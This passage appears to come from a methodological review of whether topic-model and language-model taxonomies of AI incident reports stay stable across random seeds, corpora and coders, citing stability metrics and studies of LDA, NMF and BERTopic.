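Unlike the previous two measures, the adjusted Rand index shows whether the same reports end up together. It compares how two runs treat every pair of reports. Suppose one run puts six reports into the groups {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}, and another puts them into {1,2} and {3,4,5,6}. Of the 15 possible pairs, the first run puts 6 in the same group and the second puts 7. Both runs keep 4 of the same pairs together and 6 of the same pairs apart, so they agree on 10 of 15, which gives a plain Rand index of 0.67.

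Much of that agreement would arise by chance. With groups of these sizes, the runs would put 6 × 7 ÷ 15 = 2.8 pairs together on average if the documents were shuffled. The adjusted index compares the 4 pairs with that number and with the average of the two runs' totals, 6.5, which serves as the maximum:

(4 − 2.8) ÷ (6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32

A single document has moved, and the index has dropped from 1 to 0.32. In a corpus of thousands, one document would hardly matter.

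Some studies use normalised mutual information (NMI) instead. It measures how much knowing a document's group in one run helps predict its group in the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. The six documents score 0.48. NMI does not correct for chance, so it tends to be higher for runs with many small groups. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) corrects for this.

### What a hundred runs look like

Belford, Mac Namee and Greene (2017), in *Stability of Topic Modeling via Matrix Factorization*, ran LDA and NMF 100 times each on ten collections of news, Wikipedia pages and online posts. People had already sorted all ten into categories, and the team set the number of topics to the number of those categories. They also tried NMF with starting values computed from the data. The table shows the average Jaccard overlap of the ten leading words in matched topics, for five of the ten collections:

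| Collection | Documents | Topics | LDA | NMF, random start | NMF, computed start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | 2,225 | 5 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Irish Times, 2013 | 3,246 | 7 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| New York Times, 2003 | 11,527 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 18,662 | 20 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Tweets, grouped by user and week | 40,498 | 20 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

An overlap of 0.53 means that matched topics shared about seven of their ten leading words. The words that differ can be the ones that give a topic its name. In one LDA run on the New York Times, the sports topic included "football", "giants" and "jets". In another, it included "yankees" and "mets" but not "football".

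Articles also changed main topic between runs. All 4,950 possible pairs of LDA runs on the New York Times collection differed on the main topic of at least one article, and the average NMI was 0.66. This happened under easy conditions, with long, edited articles and only seven broad subjects. The Irish Times collection, which is close in size to the 3,494 AIM records that the Fordham team used, was among the less stable.

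An average over all topics hides large differences in their stability. In *Measuring LDA Topic Stability from Clusters of Replicated Runs*, Mantyla, Claes and Farooq (2018) fitted 20 topics in each of 20 runs to 271,236 short notes by Firefox programmers describing their code changes. They then grouped the resulting 400 topics into 20 clusters of similar ones.

| | Leading words | Jaccard overlap | Rank-biased overlap |
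|---|---|---|---|
| Most stable cluster | backed, changeset, tree, closed | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Least stable cluster | update, add, https, style | 0.29 | 0.34 |

Rank-biased overlap also accounts for the order of the words and gives the most weight to the top of the list. The stable topic is about undoing earlier changes, which programmers describe with a fixed phrase. The unstable one consists of words that fit almost any note, and the team could make little sense of it. Its group contained only 18 topics, so at least two of the 20 runs produced nothing like it.

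This pattern is plausible for AI incidents too. Reports on self-driving cars have a distinctive vocabulary, whereas "bias", "data" and "system" could appear in any report. A taxonomy should therefore give a stability figure for each category, because a good average could hide a category that reappears in only half the runs.

### Why matching topics is weak evidence

In *Reliability of Topic Modeling*, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) criticise the matching test of Maier and colleagues, which they describe as standard practice. The test uses a fixed threshold of 0.7, which they suspect comes from a rule of thumb for a different statistic. More seriously, it ignores how the model distributes topics over documents.

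They demonstrate this with 10,000 artificial texts made from two topics. In nine of ten LDA runs, almost every text had one clear topic, with shares such as 99.8 and 0.2 percent. In the tenth, every text was split almost evenly between the two topics. The ten runs still received a perfect score of 1 on the matching test.

Schroeder and Wood-Doughty propose McDonald's omega, a measure from psychology. It treats the runs like the questions of a test that are all meant to measure one trait. A statistical method called factor analysis estimates how strongly each run reflects what the runs have in common (its loading, λ) and how much of its variance is error (θ):

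ω = (sum of λ)² ÷ ((sum of λ)² + sum of θ)

They calculate this from both the words in each topic and its share of each document. Their criticism of the matching test is convincing, but omega also has a weakness. It measures the reliability of all the runs combined, so it rises with the number of runs. If every run had a loading of 0.5 and an error variance of 0.75, omega would be 0.25 for one run, 0.77 for ten and 0.97 for a hundred. A researcher who publishes one run therefore can't use the omega for a hundred runs as its reliability. Omega was also 0.91, or "excellent" on the paper's own scale, when the odd run was paired with a normal one.

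The odd run misplaces only nine of the 10,000 texts when an analyst assigns each text to its larger topic. However, its figures for single texts are useless for reporting how much of the corpus is about each topic.

Their test on real complaints is closer to AI incidents. They ran LDA 100 times on 5,223 complaints about cryptocurrency companies to a US consumer agency. Omega fell from 0.92 with 20 topics to 0.82 with 50 and 0.75 with 100. They then used the topics to predict whether a complaint would get a timely response. Median accuracy rose from 75 percent with 20 topics to 84 percent with 100, but the explanation behind the predictions depended on the seed. With 100 topics, the weight of the word "case" ranged from −19.9 to 42.6, so a consumer adviser would recommend mentioning a case number or advise against it depending on the run.

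These results suggest keeping the number of topics low, but in *The Differential Meaning of Models*, Stine and Deitrick (2025) found that runs with different seeds differed most at the lowest topic count they tried. They fitted LDA to 24,378 album reviews, with ten seeds at each of nine topic counts from 5 to 1,000. They compared how each model arranged 1,000 reviews relative to one another, not the topics themselves. On their scale, 0 means identical arrangements, and comparisons with random arrangements scored between 0.92 and 1. The distance between runs with different seeds was largest with 5 topics, at 0.33, and smallest with 200, at 0.25.

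The two findings are compatible because one concerns the topics and the other concerns how the reviews are arranged. With many topics, one run may split a theme that another keeps whole, but similar reviews can still be near each other in both runs. That arrangement is enough for a search engine that suggests related incidents, but a harm taxonomy needs the same topics to appear in each run because people name and count them.

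Short texts make LDA much less stable. *Human-interpretable clustering of short-text using large language models* (2024) compares 50 seeds on 38,000 Twitter biographies and reports an average AMI of 0.25 for LDA. A clustering method based on language-model embeddings reached 0.79, and one based on an older kind of embedding reached 0.91. An analyst who runs LDA on incident titles should therefore expect the categories to change considerably from seed to seed.

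### BERTopic and taxonomies built by language models

Good figures for BERTopic are scarce. Egger (2026), in *TriTopic*, puts the adjusted Rand index between runs of standard clustering programs at about 0.72, but gives no table to support the number, and the paper promotes a rival tool. Egger also measured each method's NMI with human labels under three seeds, on four collections. The average standard deviation was 0.026 for BERTopic, 0.021 for LDA and 0.005 for NMF. These deviations are small, but they don't show that the runs agree with each other, because two runs can match the human labels equally well and still group the documents differently.

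*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) offers better evidence on the UMAP and HDBSCAN steps. Its researchers sorted descriptions of AI agents into categories and reran both steps with four other seeds. For descriptions that were in a cluster in both runs, the adjusted Rand index averaged 0.97. When they included descriptions that HDBSCAN had left out as noise, the index fell to 0.71, mostly because descriptions had moved in or out of the noise. The same movement could explain Egger's 0.72.

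So the clusters may be quite stable at their centres but unstable at their edges, which matters for incident counts. Egger's BERTopic runs left out 19 percent of documents on average, and the Fordham variant left out about 11 percent. Another seed could leave out different records and change the count of a harm even if its cluster otherwise looks the same.

The same study also checked its final categories, which agreed for 94 to 99 percent of the descriptions clustered in both runs. This suggests that descriptions are assigned to categories consistently, but it is weaker evidence about how the categories were derived, because the researchers gave each new cluster whichever original category most of its members already had. Someone who saw only the new clusters might have drawn up a different list of categories.

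The categories a language model derives also vary from run to run. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) describes a system in which several language-model agents propose and refine a taxonomy. Its developers ran it three times on each of seven collections. It produced an average of 119 categories (standard deviation 20) on questions from the website StackExchange and 166 (standard deviation 13) on requests to a digital assistant.

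For those requests, the adjusted Rand index against human labels was 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.23. When the developers counted only requests that belonged to one of the known categories, the index rose to 0.89 and the standard deviation fell to 0.01. As with BERTopic, most of the instability came from texts that fit none of the known categories. In a collection of AI incidents, such texts could include the first cases of a new harm.

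### Repeatable topics can still be wrong

Seed tests can't show that topics are right, and real texts have no known true topics to check against. Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Repeatability is not recovery*, therefore generated their own texts from ten topics they chose, using the process that LDA assumes produces documents. They made 50 corpora of 1,000 documents each and fitted LDA to each corpus 50 times with different seeds. They then compared the runs with one another and with the true topics.

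They did this for five kinds of topic, from ones with no words in common to ones that overlapped heavily. The runs generally resembled each other more than they resembled the truth. This held for all five kinds when the team compared the probabilities of all the words. When they compared only the ten leading words, the exception was topics with no words in common, for which LDA found the right leading words almost perfectly.

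Runs can agree on a wrong answer because they share the same method and settings. If LDA tends to merge two overlapping topics, it may merge them under every seed. Part of the gap may also come from the team's use of default settings, which may not match how they generated the texts. But an analyst with real incident reports can't know the right settings, and real reports aren't generated the way LDA assumes, so the result probably understates the problem.

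This agrees with Korenčić and colleagues, who found that a model's stability was unrelated to how many known topics it recovered. It also suggests that a topic with its own vocabulary, such as self-driving cars, is probably close to a real group of reports if it returns in every run. But fraud, impersonation and political deception share words such as "fake" and "video", so even a stable topic there may combine harms that a regulator needs to keep apart.

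Magsarjav and colleagues found stability useful for choosing the number of topics. Runs generally became more alike as the number of topics rose to about ten, the true number, after which agreement improved little or fell. This pattern was weak when topics overlapped heavily. Choosing by coherence gave the true number only when topics were fully separate, and too few otherwise. On 20 Newsgroups, a collection of old internet discussions, the topics' leading words were most stable near 20 topics, which is the number of discussion groups. The team warns against assuming that the most stable number is the true one, but stability would have been a useful second check on the Fordham team's choice of 15.

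### What a fixed seed can and cannot do

Many researchers fix the random seed, as the Fordham team did. Other researchers can then reproduce the topics and look for errors, but that doesn't show whether the topics are stable. If seed 42 leads to an unusual local optimum, every repetition will return the same optimum. An analyst could also try several seeds and publish the one with the most convenient topics, and readers would see only a reproducible result.

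Whether a fixed seed makes results reproducible can depend on the software. *ibUMAP* (2026) compares UMAP programs by running each five times on dozens of datasets. The widely used umap-learn produced identical output every time with a fixed seed, and never produced five identical results without one. But cuML, a version for graphics processors, gave a different result in one of five runs on one of 71 datasets, even with the same seed, device and settings.

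Maier and colleagues reduced the variation between runs by starting each LDA topic from a group of words that often occur together. More than 85 percent of topics then matched between runs for the German and British pages, and more than 75 percent for the American ones. Stopping after one round of sampling would have made the runs identical, but the topics were much less coherent, so the team recommends at least 1,000 rounds.

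The computed start for NMF worked even better in the tests by Belford and colleagues, giving perfect stability on eight of the ten collections. Topics for the other two still varied because the software used a randomised shortcut to calculate the starting values. But starting NMF from any fixed set of arbitrary numbers would also give the same topics every time. Belford and colleagues call this "redundant stability", because an analyst can't use it to judge whether the topics are any good.

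Their remedy is an ensemble, which combines many runs into one. They divide the documents into ten parts and fit NMF ten times, leaving out a different part each time. They repeat this for ten different divisions, which produces 100 models. They then stack the topics from all 100 models in one table and apply NMF again, so word patterns that recur in many models dominate the final topics. This raised the Jaccard overlap between repetitions from 0.81 to 0.93 on 20 Newsgroups and from 0.94 to 0.99 on the tweets.

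Analysts who want to keep an ordinary LDA model can choose the most typical of many runs. Rieger, Koppers and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reliability of Latent Dirichlet Allocation by Assessing Its Stability*, tested this on 7,657 articles from USA Today. They ran a 50-topic LDA model 10,000 times, in 100 sets of 100 runs, and picked the run in each set that was most similar to the others. Their similarity score for two runs is roughly the share of topics that have a match in the other run.

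| What the analyst publishes | Lowest average similarity | Highest average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Any single run | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| The most typical of 10 runs | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| The most typical of 50 runs | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| The most typical of 100 runs | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Running LDA many times mainly protects against an unrepresentative result. One of the worst runs had topics on terrorism, video games and the gender debate that had no close counterparts in three more typical runs. An analyst who had run LDA only once, with that seed, would have reported them as main themes of the newspaper. Rieger and colleagues recommend at least 50 runs, though ten already help a good deal.

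A rare harm might form its own topic in only one run in five, and choosing the most typical run would then probably leave it out of the taxonomy. Ensembles that favour recurring patterns carry the same risk. Analysts should at least read the topics that appear in a minority of runs before discarding them.

A simpler safeguard is to leave the published model as it is and mark its unstable topics. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025), a study of what people mean by openness, compares each of its topics with topics from runs with five other seeds to find the ones that don't reappear. One topic may match several in another run, so a theme that splits in two doesn't count as lost. This lenient test suits an analyst who wants to know whether a harm is present at all. But a split matters for published counts, because it could halve the size of a category.

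### A seed test for AI incidents

The 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues pooled from the three main collections would make a good corpus for a seed test, after some cleaning to remove duplicates. They told the language model that grouped the records to keep them apart when in doubt, because losing an incident to a wrong merge is worse than leaving a duplicate. Duplicates would make the categories look too stable, since two nearly identical texts end up together under almost any seed.

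The test itself could go as follows:

1. Keep the texts, the stop words and the number of topics fixed, and change only the seed. NMF needs random starting values for this.
2. Run each algorithm at least 50 times. Mantyla and colleagues fitted one model to 271,236 notes in under two minutes on a laptop, so computing time is no obstacle for LDA.
3. Calculate the adjusted Rand index for every pair of runs, with and without the reports that HDBSCAN treats as noise.
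4. For each topic in the published run, report how many other runs contain a match, and the smallest and largest number of incidents in the matching topics.
5. Ask people to name topics from several runs without telling them which run each topic comes from, since even a stable group of reports can end up with different names.

The fourth step gives more precise results with more runs. If a topic returns in 45 of 50 runs, the 95 percent interval for how often it truly returns is about 79 to 96 percent. If it returns in nine of ten, the interval is about 60 to 98 percent, which is too wide to distinguish a dependable category from a doubtful one.

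The range of counts across runs would be the most useful result for a regulator. Suppose the published run has 400 incidents of impersonation and the other runs have between 380 and 420. A rise of 100 the following year would be far too large to attribute to the seed. If the other runs had between 250 and 600, the same rise could come from rerunning the software alone.

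## Do the categories survive a change of corpus?

A harm category can appear with every random seed and still be missing from another set of reports. If it disappears in a new sample of the same collection, or when the same texts are cleaned differently (with a new stop-word list, for example), the method is probably at fault. But if it disappears between sources, such as a news database and a forum, or between periods, such as 2016 and 2026, the harm itself may be rarer in that source or period.

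Researchers on AI harm have mostly compared sources and periods. The controlled experiments on sampling and cleaning use other kinds of text.

### What each collection lets in

A topic model can only find harms that met the collection's entry rules. The AIID's rules leave much of the selection to a few people. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database in March 2025. Most submitters had sent in a single report, while a handful had sent hundreds, and the most prolific were current or former editors. The topics will depend partly on what those few people happened to read or search for.

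AIM's language models receive only the roughly 1,000 news events a day that are tagged with an AI subject. The OECD says in one place that about 10 of these a day count as incidents or hazards and in another that about 30 do, so at least 97 percent of the tagged events drop out. If reporters describe a harm without mentioning any of the tagged subjects, the models don't receive it.

Slow harms are hard to record in any of the collections. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that the AIID and the AIAAIC Repository both define an incident as a single event, and that the AIAAIC also requires it to be "sudden". The gradual loss of creative skills has no specific date. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which studied 1,331 incidents involving children, makes the same point about emotional dependence and subtle persuasion. It adds that every account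 came from a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none from a child. The Reddit taxonomy, which drew on people's own posts, does include a category for grief over lost AI companions.

Allmendinger and colleagues warn that media-based databases also contain too many incidents from large, English-speaking AI firms, which makes topics built around a company's name more likely.

### The same categories applied to different sources

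The most direct comparison of sources comes from Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*. They took 37,401 mentions of risk from model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models on the website Hugging Face. They compared these with 869 AIID incidents and with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which then held 967 risks from research and industry frameworks. All three were sorted by the repository's seven broad categories:

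| Category | Developers' model cards | Researchers' risks | AIID incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity, plus system failures | 81% | 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

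(The first row combines two categories, and its 40 percent is what remains after the other five.)

The seven categories were fixed in advance, so the comparison shows how risks are assigned to them, not whether each corpus would produce them. But the shares suggest how many records a clustering algorithm would have for each category. Overreliance and loss of agency account for about 68 of the researchers' risks but only about 17 AIID incidents. The Fordham team's BERTopic variant required 15 records per cluster, so an overreliance category would barely be possible in the AIID even if all 17 reports used similar words.

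Some of the differences may come from using different coders. People labelled the researchers' risks, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled the other two sources. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the researchers' risks, it put 32 under malicious use and 26 under misinformation that people had placed in other categories. Each group is about 3 percent of the repository, so the change of coder could account for up to three points of the five-point gap in malicious use between researchers and incidents. The 14-point gap in socioeconomic harm is much harder to explain this way, because more than four-fifths of the model's errors would have to involve that category.

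The developers' column counts repeated mentions, and 96 percent of the risk sections in model cards were exact copies of others, so it partly measures which cards people copy. The results also depend on the list of categories. When the team sorted the developers' risks with an older taxonomy from DeepMind, which has no category for system failures, more than 62 percent ended up under representation and toxicity.

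News coverage differs between countries as well. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used GPT-4o to apply the same seven categories to English-language articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The table shows the share of each country's articles that covered each of the three most prominent categories. An article can count in more than one category.

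| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |

Socioeconomic harm ranks first in South Africa and the United States, and malicious use ranks first in the other four countries. However, the team could download only 31,252 of the 178,172 articles it had selected, because many pages were gone or behind paywalls. Some national differences may therefore reflect which newspapers are free to read. The search terms, which came from the New York Times and the AIID, could also favour American concerns.

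Socioeconomic and environmental harm is the largest of the seven categories in American news but only the sixth largest in the AIID, even though the AIID also relies on news and both studies used GPT-4o to do the sorting. The most likely reason is that an AIID entry requires an event, while a newspaper can also report that AI may widen inequality or strain the power grid.

Even when a category has the same share of articles in two corpora, it can cover different harms in each. Allaham and colleagues found discrimination and toxicity in 36.1 percent of articles from right-leaning American outlets and 24.9 percent from left-leaning ones. The right-leaning outlets complained about a Google model that depicted the founding fathers as people of colour, and about chatbots biased against conservatives. The left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour,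 and on a pregnant woman arrested after a false facial-recognition match. These stories share little vocabulary, so a topic model would probably put them in separate topics, and a team that collected articles from only one kind of outlet would find only one of those topics.

### Harm to workers in two collections

Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, found 600 incidents of harm to workers in AIM and 57 in the AIID. The counts are not comparable. The AIM search covered the United States from January 2023 to August 2024, while the AIID search covered all 721 incidents then in the database. About 35 percent of the AIM incidents were "future threats", a category Ledford left out of the AIID set. AIM's label for affected workers also covers people who build AI systems, such as engineers under pressure from their employers.

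These rules don't fully explain the differences in the kinds of harm. In AIM, incidents affecting workers were concentrated in arts and entertainment, where many concerned copyright and the use of performers' likenesses, and 70 percent of them were future threats. Ledford connects this to the heavily reported Hollywood strikes. The AIID incidents included some involving hiring tools, warehouse work and shift-scheduling software. Someone who derived categories of labour harm from AIM alone might well include one for actors but miss shift scheduling.

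Neither collection makes these incidents easy to find. The AIID had no filter for workers, so Ledford searched the reports for seven terms, which matched 126 incidents, fewer than half of them about harm to workers. All six matches for "scheduling" were relevant, but only 11 of the 33 matches for "compensation" were. Reports on the same event also varied, and many mentioned the labour issue only in passing. If most reports on an unfair hiring tool discuss sexist training data, a topic model will probably group the incident with other cases of bias.

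### Categories that appear and fade

Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, three business students at George Washington University, mapped AIID reports from 1996 to 2024 in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (2024). They combined language-model embeddings with LDA and density-based clustering. Reports from 2015 and 2016 were sparse and mostly concerned robots, self-driving cars, and racism and sexism in search results. Robots had their own cluster in the map for 2015 to 2018, but coverage of them then declined sharply. By 2019 attention had moved to systems that affect many more people, such as predictive policing. By January 2022 deepfakes, bots and content moderation were beginning to separate from the central mass of reports, and ChatGPT brought a surge in coverage in 2023. Self-driving cars formed a clear cluster throughout.

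A team that derived a taxonomy in 2018 would therefore have had a category for robots and none for generative AI. The reason for each change is much less clear. The ChatGPT reports reflect a real change, because nobody could use the product before November 2022. Chen and colleagues attribute the decline in robot reports to journalists' interests, but they offer no accident figures that would show whether robots became safer. They attribute a dip in reports in 2022 to limits in the AIID's own data collection.

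Mengesha and colleagues explain this problem in general terms. A raw count of incidents depends on how likely people are to report an incident, how widely they use the systems, and how often a given amount of use causes harm. A category can grow or shrink when any of these changes. The shares of the OECD's 14 news clusters may also have changed for any of these reasons.

Model cards also changed between 2022 and 2024. Rao and colleagues report that discrimination and toxicity overtook system failures as the largest category, the share of misinformation fell by two-thirds, and malicious use rose fourfold, from 1 to 4 percent. However, the earlier catalogue had only 474 distinct risks, so the initial 1 percent for malicious use was only about five risks.

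### Why early incidents can end up in the wrong topic

Analysts who want to plot trends usually fit one model to all years. LDA then gives each topic a single list of word probabilities for the whole period, and the years with the most reports dominate that list.

Suppose a 2016 report describes a Twitter bot that posted racist messages. Suppose also that "bot" accounts for 30 of the 10,000 words in a topic on online abuse, and for 900 of the 60,000 words in a topic on generative AI, nearly all from after 2022. The factor for the word in the Gibbs sampling formula is then about 0.003 for online abuse and 0.015 for generative AI, so each "bot" in the old report is weighted five to one towards generative AI. Words like "racist" and "tweet" are weighted towards online abuse, but if there are too few of them, the report will be classed as generative AI, and the published chart will show a generative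 AI incident six years before ChatGPT.

*The Historical Significance of Textual Distances* (2018) mentions some evidence that topic models covering a long period make their finest distinctions near the middle of it, though it calls for more research. Most reports in the incident collections are recent, so the models probably make their finest distinctions among those and group the early reports into a few broad topics. Fitting a separate model to the early reports would show whether they group differently on their own, but there are few enough that an analyst could simply read them.

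### Another sample of the same texts

Each collection holds only some of the harms that occurred, so its categories should not depend on which few hundred happened to be recorded. *How Document Sampling and Vocabulary Pruning Affect the Results of Topic Models* (Maier et al., 2020) compared topic models of random samples with models of the full collections, using news articles, websites and tweets. Samples of more than 10,000 documents gave topics that closely resembled those of the full collection.

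Only AIM, with about 19,500 entries, is above that size. The pooled set of 9,001 incidents from all three collections comes close, but the Fordham team had 3,494 records, and the AIID and the AIAAIC Repository have fewer than 2,000 incidents each. There is therefore no assurance that another 1,500 incidents from the same stream of news would produce the same topics as the AIID, though this doesn't make a model of the AIID wrong.

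Leydesdorff and Nerghes (2015), in *Co-word Maps and Topic Modeling*, warn against using topic models to map the meaning of fewer than 1,000 documents. They fitted LDA to the 26 paragraphs of a manifesto on research evaluation and to 687 Google Scholar records about the Leiden ranking of universities. They compared the topics with co-word maps, which group words that often occur in the same documents. In the larger set, LDA put "university", "ranking" and "leiden" in three different topics, although the whole collection was about that ranking. The agreement between LDA's groups and the map's was no better than chance.

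That experiment is weaker evidence about small collections than the warning implies. Without stop words, the 687 records contain 4,724 words, or about seven each, which is the length of a title. The Fordham records had about 150 words each. Leydesdorff and Nerghes also used default settings and left in Spanish and French stop words such as "la" and "las", some of which became leading words of topics. The comparison with the map covered only 39 words, too few to detect moderate agreement. The result is a good reason not to fit LDA to incident titles, but it is little evidence of how LDA would perform on a thousand full reports.

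In *Topic Modelling of Empirical Text Corpora*, Hecking and Leydesdorff (2018) tested how removing documents changes the topics LDA finds. They used 6,638 case studies from a 2014 review of British university research, removed between 50 and 1,000 at random, and kept LDA's random seed fixed. They counted how many of each topic's top ten words also appeared in the best-matching topic of the original model. Removing just 50 case studies, less than 1 percent, could produce very different topics, and the changes were larger when the model had more topics. Principal component analysis, an older method that involves no random draws, was much more stable.

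However, fixing the seed doesn't keep LDA's random choices the same once the corpus changes. The algorithm uses random numbers in sequence as it goes through the words, so deleting one document shifts the draws for all the words after it, which has much the same effect as choosing a new seed. This would explain why LDA's topics changed a lot after the first 50 deletions and comparatively little as the number rose to 1,000. Hecking and Leydesdorff may have measured sensitivity to the seed more than to the missing documents.

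Murdock, Zeng and Allen (2015), in *Towards Evaluation of Cultural-scale Claims in Light of Topic Model Sampling Effects*, used a better baseline, the variation among models fitted to the same books with different seeds. They took library books on four subjects, including the history of ethics and bridge engineering. For each subject they fitted several models to all the books and others to random samples. Models of large samples typically differed from the full models by no more than the full models differed from one another. The sample size needed depended on the subject and the number of topics. The team suspects that smaller samples are enough where all the books discuss the same few authors. By the same reasoning, a model of reports about self-driving cars should need fewer reports than a model of reports about algorithmic bias.

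All these tests draw documents at random, but analysts of AI harm usually select them by searching. *The Effect of Document Selection on Query-focused Text Analysis* (Rangreji, Zhong and Field, 2026) compared seven ways of choosing 1,000 documents to answer a question. One question was how the Covid-19 pandemic had affected violence in society. With a keyword search, about 300 of the 1,000 documents ended up in topics about medical organisations, because "society" also matched "surgical society". A search by meaning produced a separate topic on violence against health workers, which the keyword search missed. Random selection found very few of the relevant topics. AIM's subject tags, Allaham and colleagues' 40 search terms and Ledford's seven could all affect the resulting categories in this way.

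### Other ways of cleaning the texts

Dropping rare words is the best-tested cleaning decision. *How Document Sampling and Vocabulary Pruning Affect the Results of Topic Models* found that even extensive pruning did not make topics worse. That is reassuring for large themes, but a model with good topics can still lack one for a rare harm. Suppose eight of the Fordham team's 3,494 records had described a new kind of fraud. The team dropped every word that occurred in fewer than ten records, so any term unique to this fraud would have disappeared. The algorithm could then have grouped the eight records only by words that also appeared in records of other harms.

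Duplicates matter when an analyst combines collections. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* did not remove duplicates of incidents that appeared in more than one repository, so a famous case could count several times.

Chen and colleagues treated each article as a separate document, which may matter even more. Richards and colleagues found up to 58 reports on a single AIID incident, enough for one incident to form its own cluster and look like a category of harm.

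### Telling an unstable method from a different corpus

When a category is missing from a second corpus, comparing the two sets of topics can't show whether the method is unstable or the harms differ. An analyst also needs to know how many topics go missing when the source stays the same. Murdock and colleagues separated the effect of the seed from that of the sample, and their design extends naturally to sources:

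1. Take two collections, such as AIM and the AIID, and limit them to the same years. Use one text per incident and the same cleaning rules.
2. Draw a sample from one collection and fit the model with many seeds. The share of topics that return is the baseline for the seed.
3. Split that collection into random halves of the same size as the sample, fit a model to each half and match the topics. Repeat this with many splits.
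4. Fit models to equally large samples from the other collection and match their topics with those from the first.
5. Where a category appears in only one collection, write a definition of it and have people look for it in a random sample of the other.

Suppose the model has 15 topics. On average, 13 reappear when the model is rerun with another seed, 11 in the other half of the same collection, and six in the other collection. The seed then explains about two of the nine topics missing from the other collection, and the choice of documents explains another two. The remaining five probably reflect the source. If ten topics had reappeared in the other collection, the two sources would look hardly more different than two halves of the same collection. The same procedure can compare periods, with early and late reports in place of the two collections.

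Keeping incidents that appear in both collections makes the sources look too similar, but removing them all leaves only incidents found in just one of the two collections, which exaggerates the difference. The analyst should report the comparison with and without the shared incidents.

The fifth step is necessary because two sources can describe the same harm in different words. Ledford's 57 labour incidents were 8 percent of the AIID. Suppose a model of AIM has no topic for harm to workers, but people who read 1,000 AIM entries find 80 such cases. The harm is as common there as in the AIID, and the algorithm has missed it. If they find only five, AIM contains little of it, and another seed or a better algorithm would not help.

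Rare harms will often fail the split-half test even when the method is sound. If a harm has 12 reports and the minimum cluster size is ten, a random half has only about a 2 percent chance of containing at least ten of them, whereas with 40 reports both halves almost always will. An analyst can lower the minimum for the halves, but should not treat the disappearance of a 12-report category as evidence that it was spurious.

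## Do different coders assign the same categories?

A new seed or corpus can change which categories an analyst derives. Even once the list is fixed, two coders may assign the same report to different categories.

Most of the published evidence on AI incidents comes from four studies. One is *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, by Lambros and Wilson (2026), two members of OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks. They had language models sort 6,639 incidents into 20 kinds of security weakness. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* sorts what organisations and courts did after an incident. Only the other two sort incidents by harm.

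| Study | What the coders chose | Reports compared | Coders | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* | One of 11 harm categories | 150 of 1,331 | Two people | Alpha 0.73 |
| Same | The main failure behind the harm | 150 of 1,331 | Two people | Alpha 0.67 |
| *When AI Fails, What's Next?* | Up to five of 32 types of response | 300 of 6,893 | Two people | Kappa 0.76 |
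| Same | Same | 300 of 6,893 | GPT-5-mini and each person | Kappa 0.84 and 0.88 |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | One of 24 risk types | About 900 of 9,001 | Two Claude models | Kappa 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Same | All labels together | 100 of 9,001 | Claude Opus 5.5 and one person | Kappa 0.92 |
| Lambros and Wilson | One of 20 weaknesses, or none | 1,200 of 6,639 | Three-model vote and one person | Same label for 25% |

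Models appear to agree with people more than people agree with each other, except in the last row, where agreement is much lower. The rows are hard to compare because the coders worked from different material and had different amounts of freedom in choosing categories.

### Two people with the same reports

For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, two team members each coded the incidents involving children. They gave each incident one category for the harm to the child, one for the wider harm to society, and one for the "failure mode", the failure most directly involved. Before any discussion, the team compared the two sets of codes on 150 random incidents. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.73 for harm categories and 0.67 for failure modes. Judging by how the incidents are spread over the categories, the coders chose the same harm category for roughly four in five incidents and the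 same failure mode for a little under three in four.

Krippendorff's standard is at least 0.80 for firm conclusions, with 0.67 to 0.80 enough only for tentative ones. The researchers follow this standard and call all their findings about failure modes provisional. The coders also flagged cases where a report left open whether harm had fully occurred but a serious outcome was plausible. Their kappa for this flag was only 0.58.

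Coders agreed least on whether an incident broke the norms of a setting or broke rules or regulations, and on whether a use was improper or malicious. These distinctions affect the three most common failure modes: violation of contextual norms (398 incidents), malicious use (228) and governance noncompliance (227). For example, Snap's chatbot My AI discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The team coded this as a violation of contextual norms, but a coder who thought first of the rules protecting minors could have chosen governance noncompliance.

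The ranking of single failure modes is therefore shaky. The study's broader conclusion, that harm to children comes more from deployment, governance and misuse than from defects in the model, is more reliable. Norm violations and noncompliance belong to one family of failures (779 incidents), and improper and malicious use belong to another (297 incidents). If coders disagree about which of the two categories in a family fits an incident, the family's total doesn't change.

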